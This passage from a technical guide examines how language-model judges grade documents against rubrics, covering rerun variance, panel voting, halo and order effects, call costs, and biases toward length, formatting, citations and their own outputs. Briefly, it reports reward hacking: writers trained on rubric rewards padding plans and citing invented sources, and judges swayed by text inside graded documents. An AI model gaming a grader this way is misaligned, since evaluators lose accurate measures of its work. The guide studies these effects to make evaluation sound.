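The same correction helped much less with individual essays. At a threshold of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Correction cut this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the threshold.

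### A reworded prompt

Rewording a rubric can affect models differently even when the meaning stays the same. When Sunkavalli used a paraphrased Portuguese rubric, the judges stayed in almost the same order from strict to lenient (Kendall's tau 0.89), but the order changed a good deal with a paraphrased English rubric (0.56). Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) make the same point in the title of their study, *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*.

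Restructuring the rubric can matter more than rewording it. Sunkavalli also replaced the five separate ENEM scores with one overall score. The resulting change in severity varied by judge, from 0.79 standard deviations in one direction to 0.41 in the other. A correction for one form of the rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model version. Paraphrasing the prompt partly restored the spread of Mistral-Small 3.2's scores but made no difference to version 3.1. A prompt tuned for one version therefore needs retesting on the next.

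If scores drop after several things have changed, it can be hard to tell whether the documents got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) develops a method for separating the two. It imitates a stricter judge by keeping the same model and adding instructions to penalise every error and always choose the lower of two neighbouring scores. A rubric writer might add such instructions without expecting them to make old and new scores incomparable.

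### Judges that agree may share a mistake

Rerunning a judge can't establish that its verdict is right, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that two judges in commercial use had a rerun reliability above 0.95 but were also strongly influenced by the order of the answers they compared.

Agreement between different models is better evidence, but different models can interpret an unclear rule the same way. In the Thai bar exam study, three examiners and 26 judges graded the same 15 answers. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading regulation does not specify how serious that omission is. One examiner treated it as fatal and gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

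Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these three answers, close to what most examiners gave. Three others fell between the majority and the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner but gave one of the answers 5.5, so no judge consistently reproduced the strict reading.

A three-judge panel had an alpha of 0.77 on all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The whole difference came from the five answers to the question where the regulation was silent. On the ten answers to the other two questions, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. With so few answers, the exact figures could easily change, but the study shows how a panel can look more reliable than human experts because it leaves out a defensible minority view. Choosing a judge for its agreement with the average examiner would also favour the majority reading.

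### Splitting the variation

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, provides methods for separating these sources of variation. Nagl recommends grading a sample of documents several times, with two judges and each version of the rubric. The score is meant to capture variation between documents, so any other variation is error.

Suppose two judges each grade three hospital reports, twice with each of two wordings of the rubric. The table gives the average score of each pair of runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. The two runs in each pair were two points apart.

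| Report | Judge 1, wording 1 | Judge 1, wording 2 | Judge 2, wording 1 | Judge 2, wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 81 | 69 | 65 | 75 |
| B | 64 | 60 | 60 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 52 | 48 | 42 | 38 | 45 |
| Average | 67 | 63 | 57 | 53 | 60 |

Each source's variance is the average squared distance from what we would predict from the other sources. The report averages are 15, 0 and 15 points from the overall average of 60. Judge 1 averages 65 and judge 2 averages 55, so each is 5 points away. The two wordings average 62 and 58, so each is 2 points away.

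The judges also differ more on some reports than on others. They are 16 points apart on report A, 4 on B and 10 on C, compared with 10 on average. Each judge is therefore 3 points from its expected score on A and B, and matches it on C.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | (15² + 0² + 15²) / 3 | 150 | 81% |
| Judges' general severity | 5² | 25 | 13% |
| Judges' differences on particular reports | (3² + 3² + 0²) / 3 | 6 | 3% |
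| Wording | 2² | 4 | 2% |
| Runs | 1² | 1 | 1% |

A full analysis also corrects for the small number of judges, wordings and runs, but the logic is the same. In this example, running a judge ten times would waste money, because runs account for only 1% of the variance.

Sunkavalli's essay study found a similar pattern in real data. Essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variance, differences in the judges' overall severity for 17%, their differences on particular essays or topics for 15%, and reruns for 8%. The study used a temperature of 0.7, and the rerun share would have been lower at zero.

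By these figures, one call to one judge has a typical error of about 98 points on an essay, measured against the average of many such judges. Ten calls to the same judge reduce this only to about 89, while one call to each of ten judges reduces it to about 31. However, the average of all twelve judges was still 88 points below the human marks, and adding more judges of the same kind would not close that gap.

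### Combining verdicts from a panel

A panel that grades with three ordered labels can combine its verdicts by majority vote, median or average. The median is the middle verdict when the verdicts are sorted from lowest to highest.

| Verdicts | Majority | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully, fully, partially | Fully | Fully | 0.83 |
| Fully, fully, not | Fully | Fully | 0.67 |
| Fully, partially, not | None | Partially | 0.50 |
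| Fully, fully, partially, not, not | None | Partially | 0.50 |

With three judges, the median matches the majority whenever there is one. When there is no majority, the median is "partially satisfied", which can be misleading. In the last row, only one of the five judges chose "partially satisfied", and the other four disagree about whether the content is there at all. A program should send such a split to a person and keep the individual verdicts. An odd number of judges prevents the median from falling between two labels.

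*Autorubric* also offers stricter and looser voting rules for binary criteria. A unanimous rule suits a safety requirement, where wrongly giving credit is the worse mistake. A rule that accepts any single "yes" suits a search for possible faults that a person will check afterwards.

Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The Thai judges' shared reading suggests that real panels fall between these two cases.

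Disagreement between judges can be more useful than their combined score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using rubric scores from other models as the reward. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge, the trained model scored about 0.34 on HealthBench. Averaging DeepSeek's scores with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowered this to 0.307. When Liu and colleagues kept the average but ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the result rose to 0.347, much better than the plain average but only slightly better than DeepSeek alone.

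### When to ask a person

You can leave a doubtful answer out of training, but the writer of a report still needs a verdict, so a person has to supply it. Deng and colleagues studied the grading of short student answers. When they required more agreement between runs, the share of answers graded automatically fell from 98.2% to 85.6%, and accuracy on those answers with binary labels rose from 77.4% to 81.1%.

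The figures imply that the judge was right on only about 52% of the additional answers it set aside, which is close to chance on a yes-or-no question. Disagreement between runs therefore did identify doubtful cases, even though the gain looks small. But the judge was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the answers it kept, often because its runs agreed on the wrong verdict.

Nagl would therefore refer a case even when the judge is confident if, for example, a quotation check fails, the document contradicts itself, the judge could not apply a criterion, or the total is close to the pass mark. Referral can cancel much of the saving. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items to match human accuracy. Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the judge's verdict, since it may sway them.

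A criterion that causes disagreement on many documents probably needs fixing. The reviewers of *SWE Atlas* removed such criteria by reading them, and repeated grading can help find them. But removing every criterion on which judges disagree would change what the rubric measures. On ResearcherBench, the two judges disagreed about critical analysis nearly twice as often as about listing items or giving enough depth. A rubric that kept only the most consistent criteria would reward reports for coverage and largely ignore the quality of their reasoning. It is better to rewrite a disputed criterion first, using human grades to settle its meaning, as Han and Kim recommend. If the judges still disagree on a criterion that matters to the reader, a person should grade it.

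## Does the verdict on one criterion influence the others?

A judge can give stable verdicts on each criterion and still grade the rubric as a whole inconsistently. Consistency across criteria can mean three things, and the hospital report can illustrate a failure of each.

| What consistency requires | How a judge can fail |
|---|---|
| The same strictness on every criterion | It accepts "mostly mild nausea" as a full account of side effects but demands exact figures for costs |
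| No contradiction between related criteria | It marks "compares the costs of both treatments" fully satisfied and "states the cost of treatment B" not satisfied |
| No spill-over from one verdict to another | It admires the chapter on side effects, then gives full credit for a cost comparison that omits treatment B |

A halo effect occurs when a judge's verdict on one criterion influences its verdicts on others. It differs from an order effect, in which the verdict on a criterion depends on its place in the list. A halo effect can hide contradictions, because a judge that marks everything "fully satisfied" never contradicts itself on criteria that describe merits.

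### One passage counted twice

Some problems come from the rubric and would remain even if the judge made no mistakes. Suppose one criterion is "names a source for every cost", with a weight of 3, and another is the fault "gives costs without naming a source", with a weight of -4. A report that gives costs without any sources misses the 3 points and loses 4 more, so one omission lowers its score by 7 points, although neither criterion is worth more than 4.

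Criteria that reward merits can also overlap, so one omission can lower the score twice. If "states the cost of treatment B" and "compares the costs of both treatments" each have a weight of 3, a document that omits the cost of treatment B loses 3 points on the first criterion and 1.5 on the second, which is partially satisfied.

The guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, require each rubric item to test one thing and to be scored independently of the others. A rubric writer can check whether two criteria overlap by trying to imagine a document that satisfies only the first and another that satisfies only the second. If neither document is possible, the two criteria are the same requirement. If only one is possible, meeting one criterion guarantees meeting the other, and the writer can merge them or lower the weight of one.

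Evidence quotes can reveal overlaps between criteria that the rubric's writer missed. A program can list every passage that the judge cites for more than one criterion, but a person has to review the list because one passage can properly support separate verdicts. For example, "Treatment B costs £600 and causes mild nausea" supports one verdict on costs and another on side effects.

Criteria about reasoning are harder to separate, because a later step may be wrong only because of an earlier one. In Germany, examiners may not count such an error twice, but they decide how much the later step still counts. Nagl found no automatic grader that had been tested on these follow-on errors. Grading each criterion in a separate call makes them harder to handle, since a prompt with only the later criterion doesn't show that another criterion already penalises the original mistake. The prompt therefore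 has to include the writer's earlier decision.

### How one verdict can affect the next

When a judge grades all the criteria in one call, it writes the verdicts in sequence. By the twentieth criterion, the previous nineteen verdicts are in its context and can influence the next one. If each criterion is graded in a separate call, the context contains no other verdicts.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that when GPT-4, a model now long out of date, scored news summaries on four qualities in one answer, its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The gap probably overstates how much one score influenced the other, because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, so their consistency scores had little variation that could correlate with coherence.

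The same paper tested the effect of order by moving coherence through the list. GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.400 when it scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last. The decline is small, but the list had only four qualities.

Telling the judge to treat criteria separately may not keep one verdict from influencing the others. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges that compare pairs of responses, gave that instruction while asking for all the judgments in one pass. Judging all the criteria together affected models unevenly. The paper's explanation is that each judgment depends on the text before it, which makes a model more likely to prefer the same response on every criterion.

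Huynh and colleagues compared joint and separate calls directly, again with older models. In one test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed each part of an instruction. Three experts had answered the same questions for 250 responses. With separate calls, Kendall's tau between the model's answers and the experts' was 0.464 for GPT-4o and 0.445 for Llama. With joint calls, it fell to 0.167 and 0.166, because both models leaned heavily towards "yes".

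The difference was much smaller on school essays. With separate calls, Llama agreed with people significantly better in 11 of 13 combinations of essay question and quality, and significantly worse in none. GPT-4o agreed significantly better in six and significantly worse in four. Separate calls therefore seem most useful for lists of yes-or-no requirements, which resemble a task-specific rubric more than broad qualities such as "organisation" do.

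Huynh and colleagues also noticed that, on two essay questions, agreement in the joint calls fell for the second and third qualities and partly recovered for the fourth. This could be an order effect, but the third quality, language, may also be harder to grade, since agreement dipped similarly there in the separate calls. Only shuffling the order of the qualities could distinguish these explanations.

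### Do current models still need separate calls?

A much newer comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), found little difference in accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded 1,021 texts both ways. The texts came from nine human-labelled sets, including chemistry answers, medical replies, essays and dialogues, and needed 5,003 verdicts in all.

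Testing three judges on nine sets gave 27 comparisons. In 16, the two methods were equally accurate to within 5 percentage points. Joint grading was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two, and the other seven comparisons were inconclusive.

Many individual verdicts still changed. The table compares the effect of switching from separate to joint calls with the effect of repeating the joint calls on about a tenth of the texts.

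| Judge | Verdicts changed by switching method | Verdicts changed by a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Switching between grading the criteria separately and grading them together changed more verdicts than chance variation between runs would explain, although the eight days between the separate and joint runs may account for part of the difference. The changes mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy changed little. The choice of method may hardly matter for ranking many texts, but it could change the verdicts a writer receives on a single report.

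Both clear gains for joint grading came from a set of learners' English essays, on which the judges were far too strict. Luna's overall accuracy on these essays rose from 14% to 20%. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% for syntax and from 8% to 19% for phraseology, but fell from 45% to 33% for cohesion. Grading the qualities together may have led Luna to apply a more even standard, improving its accuracy where it had been harshest but reducing it where it had been most accurate. A halo effect could produce the same pattern.

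The texts in this study were mostly short and had about five criteria each, so the results may not extend to a 26-criterion rubric and a long report. Peng and colleagues' judges were less accurate with joint calls on long software logs, so separate calls are still the safer starting point for long documents.

### Does scoring each item improve the total?

A simpler alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask only for an overall score. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared this with four more elaborate methods, using five older models and four sets of expert-graded material. One of those methods made a separate yes-or-no judgement for each rubric item and added up the results.

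The closest match to rubric grading is a set of 48 answers to specialised biology questions, with 1 to 22 items per question. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | One overall score | Sum of separate item scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
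| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

Scoring items separately helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, but only Haiku's difference is large compared with the uncertainty from 48 answers. On a second set, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, separate scoring gave higher error for all five models, but the logs covered only six tasks.

Dev and colleagues tested another method, in which a model breaks a general rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, with weights tuned on artificial examples. It did worse than one overall score with every model on both datasets they tried. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.098 to 0.235 when it judged whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests. The new criteria or their weights may have caused this, rather than separate scoring. Han and Kim found a milder effect when they only rearranged a rubric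 as a list of sub-criteria. Agreement among their judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations.

The other two methods, in which software rewrote or optimised the prompt, rarely beat the plain rubric and never by a clear margin. Dev and colleagues therefore recommend one overall score as the default.

That advice makes sense when only the total score matters. A total can be right even when the verdicts behind it are wrong, because undeserved credit on one criterion can offset missed credit on another. The study measured errors in totals, so it can't show which method gives a writer more accurate feedback on each criterion.

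Law exams provide further evidence for giving the judge a rubric. *GradeLegal* (2026), a study of German legal grading, reports that Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade US law school exams. The correlation with professors' grades reached 0.93 with a detailed rubric and 0.80 without explicit guidance. This comparison does not show whether GPT-5 should score the rubric's elements one by one.

### Halo effect or real correlation?

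Careful writers tend to do many things well, so even a perfect judge would give correlated verdicts. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, the average correlation among the five scores for each essay ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. The average for human marks was 0.64. These correlations reflect both real differences in quality and any halo effect.

Sunkavalli separated the two with a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model predicts 130 for grammar and 90 for argument, and the judge gives 160 and 120, both residuals are +30. When a judge's residuals for the same essay often have the same sign, the judge is probably applying a general impression of that essay to every criterion.

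The average correlation between residuals was 0.26 across the 12 judges, well below the raw correlations. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. This is good evidence that joint calls cause part of the halo effect, because the judges and essays were the same in both conditions.

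Separate calls stop one verdict from influencing another, but some correlation between verdicts remained. The judge still reads the whole essay in every call, so polished prose may influence every verdict. The correlation may also reflect real patterns in the essays that the statistical model does not capture.

People show halo effects too. Sunkavalli compared AI judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the judges' median residual correlation was 0.19, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No judge exceeded the more halo-prone rater on either set. However, the same raters had values of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included no AI judges, so figures from different analyses are not comparable.

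To test whether the verdict on one criterion influences the others, a researcher can delete the cost comparison from, say, 20 hospital reports and have the model grade both versions. The verdicts on costs should fall, while the verdicts on side effects should change no more than they would if the model graded the same report twice. If the side-effect verdicts fall by more than that, the model has a halo effect.

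A researcher can test for order effects in a similar way, by grading the same reports with the criteria in several random orders and checking whether a criterion's verdicts depend on its position. Hong and colleagues ran a simple version of this test with a reversed rubric. Reruns in the original order are again needed for comparison.

### What 26 separate calls cost

A language model can grade a 20,000-token document on 26 criteria in one joint call or in 26 separate calls. Separate calls send the document 26 times, for a total of 520,000 tokens. Caching reduces the price because the provider stores the opening of the prompt for later calls.

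In September 2026, for example, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million ordinary input tokens for Luna and $0.25 per million tokens written to the cache. The totals that Rao and Callison-Burch report imply a price of about $0.02 per million tokens read from the cache.

| Method | Calls | Document tokens sent | Cost of sending the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call | 1 | 20,000 | $0.004 |
| Separate calls without caching | 26 | 520,000 | $0.104 |
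| Separate calls with caching | 26 | 520,000 | $0.015 |

Caching therefore cuts the cost of separate calls from 26 times to about 4 times the price of joint calls. The instructions and criteria add a little to the cost of each method. Luna's answers averaged 173 tokens per verdict in separate calls and 114 in joint ones, which would add about half a cent or less to either total. For 1,000 reports and three judges at these prices, sending the documents would cost about $12 with joint calls, $45 with cached separate calls and $312 with uncached ones.

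The saving depends on the prompt's layout. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the criterion came before the text, so the cache covered only the fixed instructions, and nearly every Luna call was billed for the text again. Even so, separate grading took 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini, because the texts were short and the judges' output made up most of the bill. With a 20,000-token report, the document makes up most of the bill unless it is cached. The document should therefore come before the criterion, and one call should run before the rest, since 26 simultaneous calls may all arrive before the cache is ready.

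A compromise is to grade closely related criteria in the same call and the rest in separate calls. The judge could grade the three criteria about costs together, so that it can notice if those verdicts contradict each other without seeing its verdict on side effects. The group should be small if the document is long.

### Checking the verdicts against each other

When each criterion is graded in a separate call, the judge cannot detect contradictions between verdicts, but a program can check for them afterwards. The rubric writer lists the combinations of verdicts that should be impossible. For example, if "compares the costs of both treatments" is fully satisfied, "states the cost of treatment B" cannot be "not satisfied". Likewise, a report cannot fully satisfy both "names a source for every cost" and the fault "gives costs without naming a source".

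These rules depend on the exact wording of the criteria. A report that says treatment A costs £1,200, "twice as much as treatment B", compares the costs without stating B's cost. If that satisfies the comparison criterion, the first rule would flag a correct pair of verdicts. Whoever writes the rules should test them on a few human-graded reports before relying on them.

Human labels are needed to detect whether a judge is stricter on some criteria than on others, because logical rules cannot detect this. For each criterion, the researcher subtracts the average human score from the judge's average score on the same documents. If people average 0.60 on costs and the judge averages 0.45, while both average 0.60 on side effects, the judge is too strict on costs only. Comparing overall averages would show a gap of about 0.08 but not that it comes entirely from costs.

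Rao and Callison-Burch's data suggest that this check can detect much of a judge's inaccuracy. They compared three language models and a simpler classifier with human raters on 31 criteria. On 12 of these, the judges' accuracy was more than 15 points below a human rater's, and on 11 of the 12 their scores averaged more than half a level too low. On the 15 criteria where the judges' average score was within 0.3 levels of people's, their accuracy was at most 5.8 points below a human rater's.

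A task-specific criterion may apply to very few documents. In ResearchRubrics, each rubric covers three reports, far too few to measure how severely a judge grades a single criterion. Researchers can instead group criteria by category, such as use of references or synthesis of information, and compare the category averages.

When a rule finds a conflict between two verdicts, the program can send the document and both criteria to the judge again in one call. It should leave out the earlier verdicts, because the judge might keep one of them instead of assessing the document afresh. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a similar effect by showing judges an invented low score from an earlier round while leaving the answer unchanged. It concluded that prior scores compromise the independence of the evaluation.

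The new verdicts may be consistent and still be wrong, because the judge can remove a contradiction by changing the verdict that was correct. The program should therefore keep both sets of verdicts and their quotations. A person should settle any conflict that remains after the second pass or could change an important decision.

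## Which features of a document bias the verdict?

Bias is a change in a verdict caused by something irrelevant to the criterion. If the hospital report gives the cost of both treatments and correctly states which is cheaper, the verdict on costs should stay the same when someone adds headings, repeats every point or puts a professor's name on the cover. These features can be legitimate evidence for other criteria, such as one that requires headings.

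Much of the evidence about bias comes from pairwise comparison, which can exaggerate the risk for a rubric judge. If two reports have the same content, even a slight bias toward headings can decide which one the judge picks. When the judge grades each report separately on a criterion, such as its cost comparison, the same bias changes the verdict only if the report is close to the boundary between two labels. A bias found in pairwise comparison is therefore worth testing for in a rubric judge, but it may not appear there.

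### Length

In ResearchRubrics, longer reports scored somewhat higher. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for Google's and OpenAI's agents, so length accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in those agents' scores. The correlation was lower for Perplexity's agent, which wrote the shortest reports.

The simplest explanation is that a longer report can cover more of what its rubric asks for. Sharma and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that the judges may also have rewarded length itself. Differences between tasks could also contribute to the correlation, because each agent wrote only one report per task, and the reports therefore had different subjects and rubrics. Some tasks may both lead to long reports and have easy criteria.

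Sharma and colleagues call for an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant. For the hospital report, it could use four versions.

| Version | Words | Content | Verdicts from an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | Complete | Baseline |
| Padded | 6,000 | Same facts, with repetition and filler | Same as the baseline |
| Condensed | 1,500 | Same facts | Same as the baseline |
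| Costs replaced with filler | 3,000 | No costs | Lower on costs only |

A person should confirm that the first three versions contain the same facts. The rubric should leave out criteria about concision or digressions, because padding changes how well a report meets them. The judge should grade the original twice to show how much its verdicts vary by chance. If the padded reports outscore the originals by more than this variation, the judge rewards length. If padding makes no difference but longer reports still tend to score higher, coverage is the better explanation.

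Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper of that name about training a medical model), ran a similar experiment with pairwise comparison. Five judges compared 50 short answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, which elaborated on the answers without adding new facts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer answer minus how often it preferred the shorter one. A judge with no preference would score 0.

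| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Three of the judges clearly favoured padding. Claude favoured the unpadded answers, but by a margin of only 6 pairs in 50. Another 25 pairs each set a complete response against the same response cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete response at least 88% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing content.

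These results do not establish a length bias on single criteria. On a three-tier scale, length could affect the choice between partially and fully satisfied. The prompt that Sharma and colleagues used requires a fully satisfied criterion to be "well developed" and suitably detailed, so a judge might count padding as development and grade a partially satisfied criterion as fully satisfied.

No remedy that Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every judge. A word limit for writers is a practical alternative. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubric scores as the reward for training a model to write research plans. The plans became much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words. Such a limit stops writers from raising their scores by padding, but leaves any bias in the judge unchanged.

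### Style and formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale as before, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. As a check, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalue formatting.

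The most consistent remedy was to make the judge analyse the answers step by step before choosing. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49, so most of the preference remained. Adding a five-part rubric and repeating the comparison with the answers in reverse order worked less well, and Claude's preference rose slightly, to 0.73.

Soumik also recommends giving all texts the same formatting before grading, but did not measure the effect. For a rubric judge, a program could remove bold type and decorative headings before the judge grades criteria about content. The judge would then get the original document for criteria about presentation. Tables need more care, since removing their structure can make the numbers unreadable.

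The study did not test whether formatting changes verdicts on single criteria. Researchers could find out by grading plain and formatted versions of the same reports, as in the length experiment.

### Self-preference

A judge may favour text that it or a related model wrote. Unlike the preferences for length and Markdown, this bias has been found in verdicts on single criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models answer questions and grade one another's answers with yes-or-no criteria. For two of the three question sets, a program could determine the correct verdict, for instance by checking whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test.

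A judge's error rate here is the share of failed criteria that it wrongly marks as passed. The table shows each judge's error rate on its own answers divided by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Writing instructions | Code tests | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
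| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

Despite its ratio of 20, GPT-5 graded 97% of the code tests correctly overall. Part of the ratio may also arise because a model that misreads a programming problem could repeat the mistake when it judges its own solution. The ratios for writing instructions are less certain, and only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias there.

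The medical conversations came from HealthBench, where no program can determine the right verdict, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models. Compared with how it graded other models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 to 5 extra points out of 100. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11, and Llama 4 Maverick gave itself none. This bias affected criteria that describe faults more than criteria that describe merits, and it was also stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals.

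An advantage of a few points can change a ranking. Two of the judges in ResearchRubrics came from OpenAI and Google, whose research agents were also in the test. Google's agent led OpenAI's by only 1.3 points, so a bias the size of GPT-5's could have reversed their order, but the published scores do not show whether it did.

Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading. It was slightly stronger when the judge graded each criterion in a separate call than when it graded all of them together. But separate calls also reduce halo effects, so the better choice for a set of documents may depend on whether the judge wrote any of them.

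The safest remedy for self-preference is a judge from a model family that wrote none of the documents. When this is impossible, a panel of judges can reduce the bias. On the writing instructions, a majority vote of five models from different families did so without lowering accuracy, but some bias remained. Removing criteria on which judges often disagreed also reduced the bias, although this can remove important criteria along with unclear ones. More reasoning effort did not reduce it.

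### References and other signs of authority

A reference can make a claim look better supported than it is. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes the risk that a judge will reward an answer for citing nonexistent technical standards. A hospital report could likewise cite an invented journal article to support the price it gives for treatment B.

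Direct evidence about rubric verdicts is scarce. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. Both kinds of citation raised the models' error rates. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, so citations do more than make false claims look true. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. The models were not grading documents against criteria, so the size of the effect may be different for rubric verdicts.

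Some tests make it hard to isolate the effect of a citation. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds one or two invented citations to a wrong answer and also makes the correct answer more casual or hesitant. If a judge then prefers the wrong answer, either change could be responsible. A cleaner test for a rubric judge would add an invented reference to one copy of a report, leave everything else unchanged and compare the two copies' verdicts on criteria that don't mention sources.

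When a criterion does ask for sources, the judge may be unable to detect an invented reference from the report alone. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple automatic lookup matched human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from its databases. The researchers therefore had a language model with web search check the 31,980 citations that the lookup had called fabricated or unverifiable. A wrong year counted as a minor error, but a real title with another work's authors counted as a fabrication.

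A long list of references also doesn't guarantee quality. Sharma and colleagues report 111 citations with 81% accuracy for Google's agent and 31 with 90% accuracy for Perplexity's, or about 21 inaccurate citations compared with 3.

Labels about a text's origin can have a similar effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges comparing pairs of texts with invented labels preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as AI, and recent texts to old ones. On a set of creative writing, swapping the dates 2025 and 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points but a Gemini model's by only 4. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges rarely mention such labels in their explanations, so someone reading the explanations would miss most of the bias. The remedy is again to leave such labels out of the prompt unless a criterion concerns them.

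More generally, text inside a graded document can sway a judge.

### Leniency and strictness

A judge's severity can change the verdict as much as the document's features can. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored the artificial conversations in CHARM-100 an average of 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores still put the conversations in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Such leniency does little harm to a ranking but could let many poor documents past a fixed pass mark.

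In the research-plan study by Goel and colleagues, by contrast, human graders were more generous than the model judges. Experts checked each plan for machine-learning research against ten yes-or-no criteria and passed 79.8% of the criteria for the trained model's plans. Goel and colleagues explain that the experts generally gave credit when a plan addressed a requirement "even if imperfectly". In a separate test on computer-science papers, three frontier models passed only 35.7% of the criteria for plans by the same trained model.

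These two figures cover different research goals, and the rules also differed. The models could pass a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. The experts were more generous about partial fulfilment, which probably explains part of the gap. Even when the models used the same instructions as the experts, the kappa between their majority verdict and the experts' was only 0.297. A middle verdict would have let both groups record that a plan addressed a requirement imperfectly, instead of having to choose between pass and fail.

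*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that trained human graders sometimes applied different thresholds for partial credit when grading the same answer to a business case. Whether a model judge looks lenient or strict can therefore depend on which person it is compared with.

Judges of computer tasks tend to be lenient about unfinished work. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. They wrongly accepted about three times as many attempts as they wrongly rejected, and in about two-thirds of all their errors they accepted an incomplete task. On a three-tier scale, the equivalent mistake would be to grade a partially satisfied criterion as fully satisfied.

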